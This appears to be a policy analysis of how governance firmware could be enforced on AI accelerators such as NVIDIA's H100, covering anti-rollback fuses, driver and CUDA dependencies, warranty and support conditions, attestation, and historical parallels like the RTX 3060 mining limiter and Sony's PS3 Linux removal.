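NVIDIA gives car-computer makers more control. They choose whether to opt in to anti-rollback updates in the field, and they have separate fuses for their own software. Only one of their software components has its version number tied directly to those fuses, and that component contains the minimum versions for the others. A single fuse update can therefore lock in new minimum versions for all of the maker's boot software.

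Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022. The chip's vendor must sign the firmware for the root of trust, and the chip's owner may require a second signature. Caliptra rejects any image whose security version is below the value in the fuses, even if every signature is valid. A chip maker can disable that check with another fuse, for instance if a different component on the board already guards against rollback.

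If firmware needs the owner's signature, the owner can block a release that contains a licence check by refusing to sign it, but cannot alter the release. This adds little to the power of an operator who already refuses updates by not installing them.

The veto would be more useful to an owner who supports governance but does not fully trust the people running the machines. A cloud company could sign only governance releases, so that technicians at a distant site could not load anything else. A leasing company could restrict its customers in the same way. But an owner's old signatures stay valid as long as a vendor's do. A company that signed release 1 before changing its policy would still need the ratchet to stop release 1 from booting.

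A government that wanted ratchets on existing chips would mostly need the vendor's agreement in any of these designs. With owner signing, it would also need the agreement of the chip's owner, who is often the operator.

### What a ratchet costs operators

Operators have legitimate reasons to want to return to old firmware. For example, updates sometimes stop partway. Without a ratchet, an operator can reinstall the old version while looking for the cause. Once the ratchet has advanced, the operator has to make the new version work or wait for a newer one. The spare copy on DRIVE chips helps if one copy becomes corrupt, but after the ratchet advances, both copies contain the new version and its bugs.

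Replacement parts cause another problem. AMD requires all the accelerators in a server to have identical firmware versions, and tells customers who fit a replacement to upgrade or downgrade its firmware to match the others. A replacement with a higher ratchet cannot be downgraded. In an eight-GPU server, one failed accelerator could then force the operator to update the seven that still work, a rare case in which the ratchet on one chip can lead to updates on others. Spares bought years ago have the opposite effect, because their ratchets are still at the factory level and an operator who stocks them has chips that still accept ungoverned firmware.

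Cloud companies that let customers choose their firmware, as Oracle does, would lose some of that flexibility. If one customer's newer bundle raised the ratchets, Oracle could not offer the next customer the older bundle on those servers. It would have to reserve some servers for the older bundle or withdraw it for everyone.

The most serious drawback of anti-rollback fuses is that they can keep operators from leaving a faulty release. According to NVIDIA's release notes, HGX Hopper firmware 1.6.0 made GPUs and NVSwitches more likely to disappear from the server's internal connection when the machine was power-cycled. A reboot brought them back, and NVIDIA fixed the fault in 1.7.0. Nothing suggests that 1.6.0 prevented a return to earlier firmware. If it had, operators would have been stuck with the fault until 1.7.0 arrived.

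When anti-rollback fuses block a return to old firmware, the manufacturer can give the old code a higher security version and sign it again. How long customers wait for this depends on the manufacturer. A wait like the 20-week median that Meta experienced with faulty network-card firmware would be very expensive on a large AI cluster.

One compromise is for the manufacturer to publish the governance release first and raise the minimum firmware version enforced by the fuses a few months later, once operators have had time to find faults in the release. Any operator can return to the old firmware during those months. Raising the minimum on the first day would prevent such rollback, but it would also give careful operators a good reason to wait for others to install the release first, and some of those who wait might never install it.

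## Driver and software version requirements

An operator who refuses governance firmware may still want the newest models and libraries. NVIDIA could exploit this by making new software depend on the new firmware. A new driver would check the GPU's firmware version and not start the GPU if the firmware was too old. Later releases of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, would need that driver, and AI frameworks would need those releases. Most of these dependencies already exist, but NVIDIA documents hardly any dependencies between the driver and the GPU's permanent firmware.

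### From framework to firmware

Developers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch. The framework calls CUDA's libraries, the libraries pass work to the driver, and the driver runs it on the GPU. The driver also relies on two kinds of firmware: the VBIOS, which the GPU stores permanently, and GSP firmware, which the driver includes and loads onto the GPU at start-up.

| Link | What happens if the lower layer is too old | Enforced or recommended |
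|---|---|---|
| Framework to CUDA | No ready-made package fits, so the operator has to compile the framework | Enforced for ready-made packages only |
| CUDA to driver | The program stops with an error | Enforced, with documented ways around it |
| Driver to GSP firmware | This rarely arises, because the two come together | Matched by packaging |
| Driver to VBIOS | The GPU usually works, perhaps with faults | Mostly recommended |

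The strictest version requirement is between CUDA and the driver. NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility* lists driver 525 as the minimum for CUDA 12 and driver 580 for CUDA 13. On an older driver, a program fails with an initialisation error before it does any work.

NVIDIA is much less strict about the VBIOS. In the release notes for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA (2026) lists one driver, one CUDA release and one set of firmware that it tested together, but does not say that other combinations fail. NVIDIA's March 2026 firmware guide for the DGX H100 and H200 lists four supported operating system releases and no minimum driver. Confidential computing is an exception because it requires a minimum firmware version.

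Bugs in old firmware give operators a reason to update. On the GB200, the driver could hang after about 60 days of continuous running, and NVIDIA fixed the cause in a VBIOS release. The same release fixed a timing conflict between the driver and the VBIOS that had led to temperature problems. But operators whose clusters run well on old firmware can keep using it.

NVIDIA could add a stricter check fairly easily. Its open-source driver module already rejects GPUs that lack a particular component, as a user with an old consumer card reported in the forum thread *GT 1030 not supported by the 580 kernel driver*. A check for old firmware would work similarly, but only new drivers would include it, and old drivers would keep working.

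### Firmware that comes with the driver

NVIDIA could also put a governance feature into the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU that takes over start-up and management tasks from the server's main processor. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, this firmware comes with the driver, in a folder named after the driver version, and GPUs that have a GSP use it by default. An operator who installs a new driver therefore gets new GSP firmware without flashing the tray or cutting the mains power.

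NVIDIA could deliver a licence check quickly by putting it in the GSP firmware that comes with its drivers, because operators already change drivers to run newer software. Operators might also be able to remove the check quickly, because reinstalling an old driver could bring back the old GSP firmware. NVIDIA could presumably write permanent firmware that rejects old GSP releases, but operators would have to flash it first.

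### How long an old driver stays useful

NVIDIA deliberately makes it easy to keep an old driver. Its *Forward Compatibility* explains that data centre operators may not want to change drivers because they test each one rigorously before installing it.

Programs built with one CUDA 12 release can generally run on a driver made for an earlier CUDA 12 release, as long as the driver is version 525 or later. But a program gets an error if it calls a feature the older driver lacks, and it may also get one if it relies on PTX, an intermediate code that the driver translates for the GPU.

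NVIDIA offers a compatibility package for larger gaps, such as a CUDA 13 program on a driver from the CUDA 12 period. The package supplies newer CUDA libraries and leaves the rest of the driver unchanged. It works on all of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs but on few of its other products. NVIDIA's list of the package's contents includes no GSP firmware and no kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. An operator can therefore run new CUDA software while the GPU keeps its old firmware of both kinds. To force firmware updates through CUDA, NVIDIA would have to restrict this package.

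NVIDIA already decides which driver branches the package supports. A branch is a series of driver releases with the same leading number, so R535 covers every driver whose version number starts with 535. In its *Driver Lifecycle*, NVIDIA promises one year of fixes for a production branch and three for a long-term branch. New feature branches are for early adopters and have no set period of support.

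| Branch | Type | End of support | Newest CUDA release with the package, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2026 | 13.5 |
| R570 | Production | January 2026 | 13.4 |
| R580 | Long-term | June 2028 | 13.5 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 | 13.5 |
| R610 | New feature | August 2026 | 13.5 |

Most of the end dates come from NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*. The R570 date comes from a mailing-list message, *It looks like Nvidia has 3 types of driver branches*, which gives an R580 end date two months later than NVIDIA's.

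A driver branch can still run new CUDA releases after its support ends. R535 could run CUDA 13.5 about five months after that point. If NVIDIA gave R535 the usual three years of support, the branch dates from about mid-2023, so operators could run late-2026 CUDA software on a driver branch more than three years old. A requirement that NVIDIA introduced under the same policy would take years to affect an operator who had picked the right branch.

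Operators on an unsupported driver branch face pressure to upgrade sooner. In *Request for clarification*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user with an A800, a variant of the A100, tested packages on driver 550.54.14. CUDA 13.0 and 13.1 worked, but 13.2 and 13.3 failed. A reply said R550 was outside the scheme because it was a new feature branch. The mailing-list message instead calls it a production branch that reached end of life in April 2025, but NVIDIA doesn't support the package on expired branches missing from its table either. These are one person's tests on one machine, but they show NVIDIA's software rejecting an old driver in practice.

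### An H100 cluster frozen in June 2026

Suppose the operator of an H100 cluster installs driver 535.309.01 in May 2026 and freezes it there on 30 June, as NVIDIA's support for R535 ends. The operator changes neither the driver nor the GPU firmware after that. By late November, the cluster's position under NVIDIA's and PyTorch's published rules is as follows:

| Software | Can the frozen cluster run it? |
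|---|---|
| Programs built with CUDA 12.2 or earlier | Yes, as before |
| Programs built with later CUDA 12 releases | Yes, with some limits, which the compatibility package mostly removes |
| CUDA 13.0 to 13.5 | Yes, with the compatibility package |
| PyTorch 2.14 (September 2026) | Yes, using the ready-made package for CUDA 12.6 |
| PyTorch 2.15 and later | With a CUDA 13 build and the compatibility package, or by compiling PyTorch for CUDA 12.6 |

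PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announced the change in the last two rows. Version 2.14 is the last with ready-made packages for any CUDA 12 release. The CUDA 13 packages still support the H100, so the problem is the cluster's old driver. In the forum user's tests, PyTorch 2.13 with CUDA 13.0 ran on a driver from the CUDA 12.4 period, which suggests that the compatibility package can solve this.

NVIDIA's other libraries follow a similar pattern. For RAPIDS 26.06, a set of data-science libraries, *Platform Support* lists driver 535 as the minimum for the CUDA 12 builds and driver 580 for the CUDA 13 builds. The frozen cluster can use the CUDA 12 builds for as long as the project makes them.

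Programs on a cluster that runs R535 cannot use CUDA functions that need a newer kernel module. NVIDIA's table of feature exceptions for the CUDA 13 packages starts at driver 580, so the operator would have to test what works on R535. Customers who ask for attestation may reject such an old driver, and the operator may find it harder to get help from NVIDIA.

The operator's clearest loss is security fixes. In May, NVIDIA fixed a set of driver flaws, and GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) lists 535.309.01 as the repaired R535 version for consumer and workstation cards. A notice from OSG (2026), which serves research computing sites, lists R535 among the affected branches and includes Tesla, NVIDIA's older name for its data-centre GPUs. On 30 September, NVIDIA disclosed 98 more driver flaws and rated 63 of them high severity, according to Security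 NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). R535 had been out of support for three months by then, so the operator could not count on a fix for any that affected the branch.

According to one user, the most serious flaw in the May set requires an attacker who can already run code on the server. A cloud company that rents servers to strangers has to take that seriously, but a company that runs only its own programs may not need to.

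In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, an operator who maintains an air-gapped site for a financial company asks whether the May update is mandatory there. The site's drivers range from 535.129.03 to 580.173.02, and some of its H100s run the R575 branch, which is not listed among the fixed branches. The post is unverified and describes only one site, but the operator evidently regards even a serious security fix as something to schedule and possibly skip.

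The operator could have avoided most of these losses by moving to R580 instead. That branch receives security fixes until June 2028, about 18 months after December 2026. If NVIDIA required governance firmware only in newer branches, an operator on R580 could refuse it until then and still receive security fixes. The requirement would be much harder to avoid if NVIDIA also put it into R580's security releases. But customers choose a long-term branch to get fixes without other changes, so many honest operators would object.

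### Who needs newer software

A company that serves the same model every day has little reason to change anything, because its programs keep working when a new CUDA release comes out. It could even install a new CUDA toolkit without changing its driver. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* says that the toolkit's installers no longer include a driver, so operators now choose one separately.

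An operator that wants new models feels more pressure, because developers tend to write and test them on recent frameworks. PyTorch removed its CUDA 12.8 packages in version 2.12 and is removing the last CUDA 12 packages in 2.15. PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* explains that the 12.8 packages added work without clear benefit to users. If NVIDIA tied a later CUDA release to governance firmware, routine decisions like this would gradually pass the requirement on to PyTorch's users, even though they were not intended to make anyone update firmware.

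Buying new chips also puts pressure on operators to update their drivers. CUDA 13.4 was the first release to support Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and only as a preview. PyTorch added Rubin as a target in version 2.14 (PyTorch, 2026). An operator who adds Rubin servers to the frozen H100 cluster cannot run R535 on the new servers. The H100 servers could keep their old driver, but the operator would then have to maintain and test two sets of software. Many operators would probably prefer to run one recent driver everywhere, and a firmware check in that driver would then apply to the H100s as well.

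The pressure disappears again once new software stops supporting a chip. CUDA 13 does not support the V100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU two generations older than the H100, so requirements in future CUDA releases cannot make V100 owners update anything. The H100 is still midway through its period of software support, so NVIDIA could use new releases to press H100 operators to update now, but it will lose that option when it drops the chip from those releases.

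Operators of diverted chips also want new models, and they can download CUDA and PyTorch like anyone else. A firmware requirement would make them choose between installing governance firmware and staying on ageing software. Most would presumably keep the old software and accept the extra work.

### Open-source drivers and frameworks

An operator can remove a check from any program whose source code is public. NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel modules, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia transitioning to open source GPU kernel modules for Linux* reports that Grace Hopper and Blackwell GPUs require this open version. If NVIDIA put a firmware check there, a competent programmer could delete it and recompile the module. NVIDIA requires the modules to have the same version number as the rest of the driver, but that does not prevent anyone from changing them.

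A check in the GSP firmware would be much harder to remove, because NVIDIA publishes that firmware only as signed binaries. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that NVIDIA has moved part of the driver's central program onto the GSP, so the firmware is also hard to do without. Even Nouveau, a driver that volunteers developed independently of NVIDIA, can load the same binaries. An open driver therefore lets operators control the code on the host but not the signed code on the GPU.

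Open frameworks also weaken NVIDIA's position. PyTorch plans to keep one CUDA 12.6 build in its automatic tests so that users can keep compiling that version themselves. The maintainers are doing this for owners of older GPUs, but the operator of a frozen H100 cluster could use the same code. NVIDIA cannot stop PyTorch from supporting old CUDA releases, or stop others from doing so after PyTorch drops them. Large operators have the skilled staff needed to compile and test a framework, but small ones may not.

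However, CUDA's libraries are mostly closed source, so an operator who compiles PyTorch still needs a CUDA release that works with the old driver. If NVIDIA restricted the compatibility package, the frozen cluster could keep running new versions of PyTorch for a while, but without the features and speed improvements of later CUDA releases.

### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter of 2021

NVIDIA has already sold a GPU with a restriction that depended on both its driver and its firmware. The GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer card introduced in February 2021, ran at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying up the supply, and NVIDIA wanted to leave more cards for gamers. An NVIDIA spokesman described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, as The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Clarifies That GeForce RTX Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter Goes beyond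 Drivers* reported. NVIDIA also said returning to an older driver would not restore full speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

Within weeks, NVIDIA itself released a driver without the complete code for the RTX 3060's mining limiter. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the company gave the driver, version 470.05, to developers and Windows testers. Two German technology sites found that the card mined at full speed with it. NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people already had copies. The card accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it, and the driver had no expiry date.

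The mistake did not remove every restriction. Smith notes that the driver still checked the width of the card's connection to the computer, which hampered some mining set-ups. The driver also ran only on Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux. A miner with a suitable computer could earn about $5 a day from an unrestricted card, which was enough reason to keep the driver.

One reader asked Smith why miners could not use a driver from before the limiter. He replied that no such driver existed for the RTX 3060, because every earlier driver that supported the card had the limiter. An H100 operator could use an older driver, since all the drivers NVIDIA has published for the chip so far work without governance firmware.

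In May 2021, NVIDIA announced that it would extend the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". It did not slow down cards of those models that customers already owned. It also required a driver with a revised limiter for new shipments of the RTX 3060.

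## Support, warranty and replacement parts

An operator who can manage with an old driver still needs working hardware. GPUs fail, and most owners rely on NVIDIA or the server's maker to replace them. A vendor could therefore refuse repairs, technical help or future sales to customers who do not install governance firmware. NVIDIA's support terms for its own servers contain no such condition, although they leave room to add one.

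### What the written terms require

NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) cover the company's own servers. A customer has to buy a support plan together with the machine. If a part proves defective, NVIDIA ships a replacement by the next business day after approving the return. No clause requires recent firmware, but other things an operator does can affect the cover:

| What the operator does | Effect under the 2023 terms |
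|---|---|
| Keeps old firmware | None stated |
| Runs an "invalid" software or hardware configuration | NVIDIA does not cover it |
| Has an outside firm repair the server | NVIDIA does not cover defects or damage that result |
| Opens the original case to repair it | Support is void |
| Sells or transfers the server | All services end |
| Keeps a replaced part for more than ten days | The customer pays for the replacement |

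The terms apply only to products used as intended in NVIDIA's published documentation. NVIDIA could therefore name a minimum firmware version in that documentation and treat anything older as an invalid configuration. A customer would probably dispute this, since NVIDIA has documented for years how to roll back to older firmware.

NVIDIA could also change the terms openly. Revised terms bind existing customers as long as they apply to customers generally. NVIDIA could therefore require every DGX customer to run governance firmware, but could not impose that requirement only on an operator it suspected of wrongdoing. A customer who had already paid for several years of support might challenge the change in court, and the outcome is hard to predict.

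The terms give NVIDIA no explicit right to remove features after a sale, but customers acknowledge that a product may not be "capable of being restored to its original condition" after service. That would weaken an operator's complaint if its server came back from repair with new firmware. The optional four-hour replacement plan also requires customers to tell NVIDIA when they move a server to another site, which is a crude form of location reporting by contract.

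NVIDIA is stricter about software. Its Enterprise Support Policy of August 2026, which covers enterprise software and cloud services, lets customers buy support only for the most current version. Customers who renew after letting support lapse have to pay for the gap and may face restrictions on which versions qualify. NVIDIA could write a similar rule for firmware.

Elsewhere NVIDIA only advises customers to update. In the licence for NMX-M, one of its management programs, NVIDIA "encourages" updates and warns that customers who skip them may have compatibility problems. In its *References and Guidelines*, it promises to keep answering support requests about deprecated software, meaning functions it plans to remove.

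Dell's guidance on GPU firmware does not make support conditional on following it. AMD requires replacement accelerators to have matching firmware, which can mean downgrading a new part. This suggests that AMD does not require the latest version.

### What support staff can ask for

A support engineer can ask for an update even if no written rule requires it. Under the DGX terms, NVIDIA can resolve a case with hardware, software or a workaround, or can close it. The customer must identify the product version and supply diagnostic data, and NVIDIA need not meet its own obligations if the customer does not cooperate. If the engineer says that the newest GPU tray package contains the fix, an operator who declines it may be left with the fault.

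Dell may follow the same practice, since its guidance opens by referring to customers who have been "instructed to update". Neither company publishes figures on how often its staff insist on an update. Whether an operator has good grounds to object presumably depends on the fault. Old firmware can plausibly cause occasional errors, so a request to update first is reasonable in those cases, but old firmware is unlikely to explain a broken fan or a burnt circuit board.

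An operator that lost NVIDIA support for refusing governance firmware might be unable to download that firmware after changing its mind. According to NVIDIA, a support contract gives customers access to the portal where they download firmware and request replacements, and NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide* says that renewing the contract preserves access to new software releases. To avoid locking out such operators, NVIDIA would have to make the governance release available to everyone.

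### Petrie's conditions on warranty and future purchases

Petrie would prefer a regulation that compels owners to update chips they have already bought. If that is not possible, he suggests making the update a condition of keeping the "presumption of approval" that some buyers have at BIS, under which officials grant export licences for future chip purchases by default. He adds that the manufacturer might also make the device's warranty conditional on the update.

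The purchase condition affects only operators who need an export licence and intend to buy more chips. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants the next generation of chips therefore has a strong reason to update its firmware. The condition does not affect a company that buys chips in the United States for an American data centre, because that purchase needs no export licence.

The warranty condition weakens as chips age. Industry sources told Reuters that NVIDIA's warranty normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). On that basis, an H100 sold in autumn 2023 is out of warranty by December 2026. The chips that have been in data centres longest can get governance firmware only through a retrofit, and their owners have the least warranty left to lose. DGX support plans can be renewed, so NVIDIA would keep some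 influence over DGX customers.

Both conditions also depend on the proof Petrie wants that the ratchet has been raised. Without that proof, an operator could collect the benefit and then roll back the firmware. Petrie describes the incentives briefly and does not estimate how many owners would respond to them.

### Repair shops in Shenzhen

Holders of diverted chips in China already do without NVIDIA's support, because US law bars the company from repairing or replacing restricted products there. An independent repair industry has developed. In July 2025, two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen companies offered repairs and that their own work was mostly on H100s.

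One of the two firms had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began repairing AI chips in late 2024. By the following summer it was repairing up to 500 a month, charging 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. It also had a test room with space for 256 servers, where it could reproduce a customer's data centre. The other firm could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a GPU's original price.

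Together that is up to 8,400 chips a year from two firms. These are the firms' own figures and describe their busiest months or their capacity, so the true volume may be much lower. They still show that the trade was more than a few technicians repairing the occasional card. The firms replace broken parts, repair fans and circuit boards, and diagnose and fix faulty GPU memory, none of which obviously requires newer firmware.

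The repair firms' customers evidently found it worth paying a small fraction of a chip's value to bring it back into use. This suggests that an NVIDIA spokesperson was wrong to tell Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". NVIDIA may be right about large clusters, where operators need help with networking and software as well as with single broken GPUs. Reuters did not report how reliable the repaired chips are.

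### When it pays to update

An operator who cares only about money installs governance firmware when the expected loss from refusing is greater than the cost of accepting. In symbols, the operator updates if

p × (R + S + F) > C

where p is the chance that the vendor or government carries out its threat, R is the cost of losing free repairs, S is the cost of losing technical support, F is the expected loss from reduced access to future chips, and C is the cost of the governance feature.

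The figures below are invented for illustration, in dollars per GPU per year. They assume that a GPU earns $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year, and that a new one costs $30,000. The cloud company's chips are under warranty. The feature is offline licensing, and the regulator will not license diverted chips.

| | Cloud company | Holder of diverted chips |
|---|---|---|
| R: repairs | $1,500 (one GPU in 20 needs replacing) | $0 |
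| S: technical support | $200 | $0 |
| F: future supply | $500 (a 20% chance of losing $2,500 in profit) | $0 |
| **Loss if the threat is carried out** | **$2,200** | **$0** |
| Installation | $4 (two hours of lost work) | – |
| Testing and administration | $50 | – |
| Risk of a faulty licence check | $3 (a 1% chance of losing a week) | – |
| Customers who leave | $175 (1% of revenue) | – |
| Chip stops working | – | $17,520 |
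| **C: cost of the feature** | **$232** | **$17,520** |

The cloud company updates if it thinks the threat is more than about 11% likely to be carried out. The main uncertainty is how many customers would leave. If the feature cost the company a tenth of its revenue instead of a hundredth, C would rise to about $1,800, and the company would update only if it thought the threat was more than 80% likely to be carried out.

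The warranty matters just as much. Once the warranty and support plan have expired, only the $500 for future supply remains, and the threshold rises from 11% to 46%. If the company also does not plan to buy more chips from the vendor, it has no financial reason to update. Even a company willing to update might delay, because p in the same formula is close to zero until the vendor announces a date after which it will refuse repairs, so waiting costs almost nothing.

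The holder of diverted chips has nothing to lose by refusing, so it would refuse even if the feature cost very little. A vendor could not realistically buy this operator's cooperation with free repairs either. BNN Bloomberg reports that GPUs usually need repair after two to five years, so at the first Shenzhen firm's prices, repairs cost between $280 and $1,400 per GPU per year. Even if NVIDIA could legally offer them free, the operator would save less than a tenth of what it would lose when the chip stopped.

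A real operator would also consider its reputation, its relations with the government and the trouble of negotiating with its own customers. These concerns would probably push a large cloud company further towards updating, but they would hardly change the result for the holder of diverted chips.

### Sony's removal of Linux from the PlayStation 3

Sony once used a firmware update to remove a feature from consoles it had already sold. Early PlayStation 3 consoles had a feature, "Other OS", that let owners install Linux. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (March 2010) announced that the next release would disable it, citing "security concerns". The update came out on 1 April.

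Sony told consumers and organisations that they could decline the update. The old firmware kept working, but Sony withheld the services that most owners had bought the console for. Anyone who declined could no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network, and so lost online play and chat. They also could not play new games or Blu-ray discs that required firmware 3.21 or later, or copy-protected video from a media server.

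This put no immediate pressure on an owner who wanted only a cheap computer. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, had linked 336 consoles into a supercomputer and ordered more. Milian (2010), in *Is the Air Force's Playstation 3 supercomputer program on its last life?*, puts the cost of the programme at $663,000 and the second order at 1,700 consoles. Engadget's *Air Force feels afterburned as Sony clips the PS3's Linux wings* (2010) gives 2,200. Both articles say the cluster did not need the update because nobody played games on it.

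The difficulty was replacing consoles that broke. Sony had already left Other OS out of the slimmer model introduced in September 2009, so the laboratory could not use new consoles as replacements. Engadget reported that, according to the laboratory, Sony also installed the latest firmware on refurbished units. A console sent for repair, or its replacement, could therefore come back unable to run Linux. These reports appeared six weeks after the update and describe a problem the laboratory foresaw. They do not show that it ever had to shrink the cluster.

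NVIDIA could introduce governance firmware through replacement accelerators. Its DGX terms already allow it to send new or refurbished parts, and Petrie proposes that manufacturers load governance firmware and raise the anti-rollback ratchet on new chips at the factory. If manufacturers did this with replacement parts too, the firmware would gradually enter data centres whose operators had never agreed to install it.

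Suppose one GPU in 20 fails each year, independently of the others. After three years, NVIDIA would have replaced about 14% of the original GPUs, but about 71% of eight-GPU servers would contain at least one replacement. Under a matching rule like AMD's, most servers would need their older GPUs updated too, unless the operator had old spares or could move working GPUs from other servers. This would not affect a diverted server, because its operator does not send parts to NVIDIA.

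#### The lawsuit

PlayStation owners sued Sony in a case that lasted eight years. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected their warranty claims in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2014). Sony's terms had warned that updates "may cause some loss of functionality", and its hardware warranty lasted only one year. The court also rejected a claim under the main US anti-hacking law because the owners had installed the update voluntarily.

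However, the judges revived the claims for false advertising and unfair competition. The owners said they had paid extra for a console that could both run Linux and use the online network, and that Sony later made them choose. They also argued that they could not reasonably avoid the harm, since refusing the update meant losing the network. The judges found these allegations sufficient for the case to continue, but did not decide whether they were true.

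A judge rejected the parties' first settlement in January 2017, partly because so few people had made claims, according to Truth in Advertising's *PlayStation 3*. Under the revised settlement, Sony would pay $65 for each valid claim. Courthouse News' *PlayStation Settlement* puts the total at $3.75 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the revised settlement in June 2018, and its order, *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018), records no admission of fault.

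A clear warning in the contract protected Sony from the warranty claims, but not from the claim that its advertising had misled buyers. NVIDIA has said that its GPUs contain no kill switch. A vendor that sold accelerators on that promise could face a similar claim if it later added a licence check. The precedent is limited, however, because the settlement covered people who bought consoles for personal or household use, and several of the revived claims rested on California's consumer laws. A cloud company would rely more on its negotiated contract.

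### What the vendor stands to lose

NVIDIA has good commercial reasons not to make support depend on governance firmware. Its customers spend heavily on hardware they expect to control for years. If one update can add a licence check, they may suspect a later one will restrict which models they can run or which countries they can serve. Some would buy from a competitor, and others would design their own chips. Those who stayed might demand contracts that forbid NVIDIA from removing features.

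The reaction to Sony's update gives some idea of how much trust a vendor could lose. The announcement drew more than 7,400 comments. Several owners said they would buy no more Sony products, and one wrote that the company "could do this at any time". Mostly angry owners comment on such announcements, so their threats are weak evidence about sales. But some also said they would stop installing updates. If accelerator customers reacted that way, the vendor would find it harder to deliver ordinary security fixes, and even operators with no objection to governance might wait longer before installing a release.

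Withholding support would also damage the vendor's business, because it would turn away customers who had paid for help and leave faulty or insecure machines in use under its brand. A large customer could threaten to cancel its next order, which may be worth far more to NVIDIA than compliance from that customer's old chips. The vendor might then quietly make exceptions, and operators who expected this would estimate p to be low.

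Petrie expects manufacturers, whose priorities differ from those of regulators, to want a cheap mechanism that disturbs customers as little as possible. He suggests looser export controls as an incentive. If offline licensing persuaded the US government to allow sales that it now prohibits, a manufacturer could gain more customers than it lost. Governments might also relax the controls on a chip if independent researchers searched its licensing system for serious flaws and found none.

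That trade is easier to arrange for new chips than for old ones. A buyer who could not otherwise get an accelerator may accept a licence check as a condition of getting one. A customer who bought an H100 without a licence check in 2023 gains nothing from NVIDIA's sales to other buyers. To persuade that customer to accept a check now, the vendor would have to share some of the benefit, for instance through a longer warranty or earlier delivery of new chips.

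## Proving to others which firmware a chip runs

A vendor that makes repairs or future sales depend on governance firmware needs to know which customers have installed it. Version numbers that an operator reads from its own servers are poor evidence, because the operator controls the software that displays them. Attestation avoids this problem by having the chip sign a report of its firmware with a key that the operator cannot normally extract.

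### How NVIDIA's check works

Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes the procedure for the H100. NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each chip's fuses during manufacture, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. A check then takes six steps:

1. The verifier, the software that judges the report, generates a random value of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU.
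2. The GPU combines the random value with measurements of its firmware and configuration, and signs the result.
3. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
4. It checks the signature and confirms that the report contains the random value it sent.
5. It fetches the reference values for the driver and VBIOS versions in the report, checks NVIDIA's signature on them, and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind that signature.
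6. It compares the measurements with the reference values and returns a signed verdict.

The random value stops an operator from saving a good report and sending it again later. The measurements cover the VBIOS and, according to NVIDIA, the hardware configuration, the GPU's state at start-up and while running, and the low-level code that the driver loads onto the GPU. If an operator brings back old GPU code by reinstalling an old driver, the change should therefore show up in the report. Researchers have published physical attacks on attestation, so a valid report is strong evidence but not proof.

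The verdict has no effect by itself. Whoever asked for the check applies their own policy to it, and may accept a GPU even if some measurements do not match.

Nearly every check involves NVIDIA. It offers a cloud verifier and one that customers can run themselves, and both use its reference values. Intel also runs a verification service, but in the setup Intel documents, NVIDIA's service still verifies the GPU. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025, users of its attestation services would need an access key tied to an NVIDIA account. It could presumably refuse a key to a verifier it did not want to serve. When it provides the service, NVIDIA also collects the GPU's unique identity and the user's IP address, which can give it a rough idea of where a particular chip is.

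### What an H100 operator has to switch on

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service does not use attestation on the H100, but the chip can sign attestation reports when its confidential computing mode is on. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who cannot retrieve a report to check that this mode is enabled. The mode needs a server processor with matching security features, so an H100 in a server without one may have no way to prove which firmware it runs.

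Confidential computing restricts what the GPUs can do. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported two versions of the mode on Hopper GPUs. One gives each virtual machine a single GPU. The other works only on air-cooled HGX servers and gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs. Neither works with GPUDirect RDMA, which large training clusters commonly use to move data directly between GPUs and network cards. A company that trains large models would therefore probably switch the mode on only for an inspection. The host can do this with a command, but the GPU has to reset and clear its memory, which ends any job it is running.

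A cloud company that sells confidential computing has to keep confidential mode on, which limits its choice of driver. NVIDIA's Secure AI operations guide (2025) lists both of the usual ways of running new CUDA software on an old driver as unsupported in that mode. The H100 cluster frozen on driver 535 depended on them. In confidential mode, its operator could count only on CUDA 12.2 and earlier unless it updated the driver. Customers who insist on attestation therefore add to the pressure to update that software requirements create, at least for operators who rent out their GPUs this way.

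### Withdrawing the reference values for an old release

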